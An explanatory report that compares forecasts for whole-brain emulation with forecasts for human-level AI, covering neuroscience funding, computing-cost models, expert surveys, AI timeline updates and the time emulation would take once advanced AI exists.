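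Emulation also benefits from general neuroscience research, but estimates of funding for that research vary widely. Mesa (2025), in *Establishing a baseline*, found that neuroscience grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. A 2026 forum memo on emulation put worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, which the NIH figures suggest is much too low.

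The two figures don't measure the same thing, because NIH's categories combine basic research with clinical, behavioural and social studies (*Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*, 2026). Even so, the memo's figure could be right only if less than 5% of NIH's neuroscience grants went to basic research and no other funder in the world contributed anything.

The BRAIN Initiative, an American programme, develops tools for studying the brain and funds work towards a mouse connectome. It received $680 million in 2023, more than the memo's total for the whole world, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Its budget then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) reports a partial recovery to $429 million for 2026, but $195 million of that comes from a law whose funding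 ends after this fiscal year.

Larger budgets don't always pay for more projects, either. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026) reports that NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, partly because it paid for several years of some grants up front.

Worldwide spending on basic neuroscience is therefore probably several billion dollars a year, though the official categories are too broad to give an exact figure. Very little of it goes to emulation. At $100 billion, the first scan of a human brain would cost nearly ten years of NIH's neuroscience budget, but less than the technology industry now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

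## When could each route succeed?

Most forecasters expect human-level AI years or decades before anyone emulates a human brain. Some expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, while forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the 2030s to well into the next century. Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation, but growing, preserving and imaging tissue would still take months.

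### Dates from the price of computing

The 2008 roadmap's dates are based on the falling price of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second each level of detail would need, then worked out when a $1 million computer would be that fast. They used an optimistic trend from supercomputers, in which the processing power a dollar bought grew tenfold every 3.7 years, and a cautious one from ordinary computers, in which this took 6.4 years.

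| Level of detail | Operations per second | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Ion channels and currents | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |

A $1 billion project could afford 1,000 times as much computing, which would bring the dates forward by 11 years on the optimistic trend and 19 on the cautious one. The cautious date for level 5 then becomes 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier.

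The cautious trend has been fairly accurate. It implies that $1 million should buy about 3 × 10^15 operations per second in 2026. At $2 an hour, $1 million rents 57 H100 chips for a year, which together perform about 4 × 10^15 operations per second. This check is rough because it compares renting with buying, but the optimistic trend overshot by a factor of about 20,000.

Cheap computing hasn't produced emulations, however. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the computers of 2008 were already fast enough to emulate a honeybee, which has 950,000 neurons, but eighteen years later nobody has emulated even a worm with 302 neurons. The roadmap's dates are estimates of when a computer could run an emulation, not of when anyone would have the data to build one.

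### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other obstacles. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for whatever is uncertain, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread out. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program drew:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, usually close to level 5, which determines how much computing it takes
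- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for the price of computing, which eventually levels off
- a year within the next 30 when large-scale research begins
- the time needed to develop scanning after that, typically about ten years
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, which varied much more widely

An emulation becomes possible when the last requirement is ready:

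T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Suppose research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 25, and the computing becomes affordable in 2061. The emulation arrives in 2061, although the science is ready in 2055.

Among the runs that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all runs, computers never became good enough. When Sandberg used an older set of computing prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of failures rose to 51%.

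Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines the author's own guesses. Its budget also covers only computing, so in the model scanning takes time but costs nothing. This omission matters more now than it did in 2014, because a scan of a human brain, at $4–100 billion, now looks more expensive than the model's largest computing budget.

The model is still useful for thinking about how much warning people would get. If computing were the last obstacle, researchers would emulate small animals years before they had enough computing power to emulate a human. If neuroscience were the last obstacle, the field might seem stuck for decades and then advance suddenly. The present looks more like the second case, because computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but researchers still haven't emulated the worm.

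### What neuroscientists and developers expect

In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone had emulated at least one worm, mouse and human.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are medians of people's judgments and weren't calculated from a model. The dates for human emulation are especially coarse because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Only about 10% of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%.

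Schons is more optimistic, based on trends in technology and dozens of conversations with experts. Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for costs ten times as high and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which could move the human date to as late as the 2090s. The human budget also depends on mapping getting cheaper, since Schons puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

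Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, has the earliest target. It plans to emulate a mouse within two years, or by about early 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* calls this timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute at MIT expect mapping a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Mapping one in two years would require 40 of the fastest electron microscopes running continuously and, even with PATHFINDER, about 1,850 full-time proofreaders, and it would leave no time to build or test the model. Eon was only beginning to raise money in March 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026).

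Part of the disagreement comes from what each forecaster means by a human emulation.

| Forecast | Method | Human date | Type of emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Price of computing | Before 2050, if level 5 is enough | A copy of a particular brain |
| Sandberg | Random draws for computing, scanning and neuroscience | Median 2064 | A copy of a particular brain |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey | Median 2125 | Behaves indistinguishably from the original |
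| Schons | Technology trends and interviews | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Generic |

Only the survey's definition clearly requires a personal emulation. The two earlier forecasts describe copying a particular brain, but their calculations don't depend on keeping that person's memories, because a generic emulation would need just as fast a computer. Schons explicitly excludes personal emulation, calling it "yet another step up the speculation ladder", so the late 2040s are an optimistic date for the easier goal of generic emulation.

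### Forecasts for AI in late 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

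Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Without AI's help, progress would have a speed of 1, so with it the speed is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025.

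The estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing Anthropic's staff. METR combined many test results into one score, whose growth increased from about 15 points a year to about 29. The 95% confidence interval for this acceleration was a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in every case, those extremes mean that AI speeds up progress by either 8% or about 150%. METR also judged that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

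The same forecasters were less confident earlier in the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to 75%.

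In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but moved their dates only slightly earlier. The large shift in November therefore depends mostly on one estimate about one company.

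*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives a slower forecast, with human-level AI arriving within 20 years and probably within five to ten (about 2031 to 2036). The two forecasts can both be right because they concern different milestones. AI could outperform every AI researcher in 2027 and still be unable to do other human work, such as repairing a boiler.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026,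 and models reached 94% by September. Mostly, only company leaders were too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Eighteen months is a short track record, and forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores could still be too optimistic about when AI will handle every kind of job. Nobody has scored emulation forecasts in the same way, partly because few of the predicted dates have passed.

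### What the data comparison adds

The data each route needs helps explain why AI can advance faster than whole-brain emulation, though it doesn't determine when either will succeed. Developers can copy training text at almost no cost, and by doubling their chips they can double the number of attempts a model makes at checkable tasks in a day.

Software would speed up neuron tracing, and more microscopes would speed up imaging, but other steps in emulation take roughly the same time however much a project spends. Chemically preparing a brain takes several weeks or more, according to the memo, and growing neurons for experiments takes months. Researchers can study 1,000 mice at once, but finding out how their memories change over a year still takes a year.

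Data are only one constraint. If success depended only on the amount of data required, researchers would have emulated the worm decades ago. AI also depends on algorithms, computing, electricity, money and regulation, and more text won't help with a skill that needs a training method nobody has invented. Even a perfect scan of a brain would be useless if there turned out to be no level of detail below which an emulation could safely ignore the rest.

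### How long emulation would take after human-level AI

If human-level AI comes first, it could help researchers build emulations. In the memo's scenario, it arrives tomorrow and soon leads to superintelligence. AI would then trace and proofread neurons at almost no cost and design better experiments, but three physical stages would remain, each depending on results from the one before.

| Stage | Time | Why it takes this long |
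|---|---|---|
| Working out the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, each needing one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Weeks to scan each brain, then one or more rounds of corrections |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |

Adding the stages gives 7 to 20 months. The memo's author puts the minimum at about six months, since the stages could overlap a little. Getting close to that minimum would require about $10 billion of equipment, computer simulations that replaced most of the experiments, and no failures. The author thinks the work could easily take more than a year, especially if researchers wanted to test monkeys before a person.

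Even with the faster light-sheet microscopes that nobody has built yet, imaging a brain in three months would take 64,000 machines and cost $11–16 billion, close to the memo's rough figure. According to an appendix to the memo, manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so production would have to expand enormously while other researchers were still working out the rules.

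Replacing experiments with simulations would also require a major advance. With current methods, simulating a synapse's molecules costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as doing the experiment. If computing became ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, cheaper hardware alone would take 19 to 26 years to close that gap. The memo's estimate therefore relies on AI finding much more efficient algorithms.

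Testing is probably the weakest part of the schedule. A daily error of 0.1% in synaptic strength would compound to only 13% after four months but would be disastrous over ten years. A mouse emulation could therefore pass a four-month test with rules that would eventually ruin a human emulation. The memo acknowledges that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to validate.

Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply along the whole process. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many of them require expensive equipment, slow chemistry and skills that people learn through years of laboratory work. A simple formula shows why this matters:

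total time = physical time + digital time / speed-up

Suppose a 20-year programme consists of ten years of laboratory work and ten years of analysis. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the programme still takes 10.1 years.

This doesn't directly contradict the memo, whose author agrees with Schons about the years before human-level AI. The memo's estimate of about a year applies only once AI can do all the intellectual work and a project can run thousands of machines in parallel. The estimate is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, because it depends on AI transforming laboratories and factories as well as software, and assumes that nothing important about neurons remains undiscovered. Schons warns that new findings could complicate the task.

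If the minimum were achievable, the date of emulation would depend mainly on when advanced AI arrived. Human-level AI in 2028 would allow a human emulation in 2029 at the earliest, and its arrival between 2031 and 2036 would allow one between 2032 and 2037. The second range is close to the most optimistic forecast from Eon's side. According to a TBPN Digest headline, Wissner-Gross expects minds to move to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. Nobody has shown that today's methods could meet that timeline without much more capable AI.

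Someone would still have to want an emulation enough to pay for it. According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. At $40,000 an hour, the equivalent of one hour of human work would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional and far less for AI. Companies would have little reason to use emulations as workers, so most of the demand would probably come from people who wanted to preserve a particular person.

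### Why emulation once seemed likely to come first

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that emulation might arrive before human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extending existing technology, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They also argued that emulating a brain would not require understanding how it works as a whole, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change.

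*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* associates a similar view with Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 2007 workshop. Hanson had been writing about the economic effects of copyable brains since 1994.

Some of these premises have failed. AI developers now have many ways to measure progress, including prediction errors, test scores and METR's time horizons. They also turned out not to need a theory of intelligence. Emulation was attractive because it would let engineers copy abilities they didn't understand, but training a neural network also lets them reproduce many of those abilities without understanding them.

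Sandberg and Bostrom also expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles to large-scale emulation. They were right about the money. But as computing became cheaper, AI developers could use it immediately because they already had text to train on, while emulation researchers had far less data to use.

The idea that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it looks weaker, though it hasn't failed outright. *8 examples* discusses the puzzle of why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. In principle, an emulation team could include the receptors without knowing what they are for, but if the emulation then behaved strangely, the team would have trouble finding the mistake. When the escape pathway failed in Minnick and colleagues' fly model, they knew to add an electrical connection because earlier research had shown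 how the real pathway works. For most of the human brain, no such research exists. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that doing that research could also lead to brain-like AI before the emulation is finished.

### What could reverse the order

A long halt to AI development is one possibility. How long it would have to last depends on when it began. If the world first developed AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work of emulation, and kept using that AI during the halt, emulation might need only a year or two. If AI development stopped at today's level, Schons's dates suggest the halt would have to last more than 20 years.

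The memo assumes that a halt has the same chance of collapsing every month. The chance that it outlasts an emulation project is then

e^(−T/L),

where T is the length of the project and L is the average length of such a halt. If both are one year, the chance is 37%. For a 20-year project and a halt that lasts five years on average, it is less than 2%. The memo's author gives only a 1% chance that emulations would help make AI safer and that countries could also agree on a halt. Those numbers are guesses, but they show how much would have to go right.

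Spending as much on brain mapping as on AI could also change which arrives first. The memo's author thinks that hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation significantly closer, but doubts that anyone will spend so much before human-level AI arrives. The field is too small to use even $1 billion quickly. The author expects extra money to make almost no difference if human-level AI is less than five years away. A $100 million investment would shorten the work that remains after human-level AI by only about a week, because advanced AI would redo most of what the money had funded.

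Money spent on emulation now would matter more if AI progress slowed. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, builds on an argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner that the growth in spending and computing behind this decade's unusually fast AI progress can't continue for long. If human-level AI doesn't arrive before that growth slows, it could take much longer, and Koene sees emulation as a hedge against that delay. The acceleration that METR reported in November makes such a delay look less likely than it did in 2024, but emulation would still have more time if AI remained stuck on skills such as physical work or long-term judgment.

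Emulation could also prove easier than expected. In Sandberg's model, some of the early successes came from runs in which a fairly crude copy of the brain was enough. The first good test will be the fly or zebrafish emulation that Schons expects in three to eight years. If simple neuron models and a connectome are enough to reproduce an animal's full behaviour, including how it learns, researchers may be able to skip much of the molecular work for mice and humans, though they would still have to scan a whole human brain.
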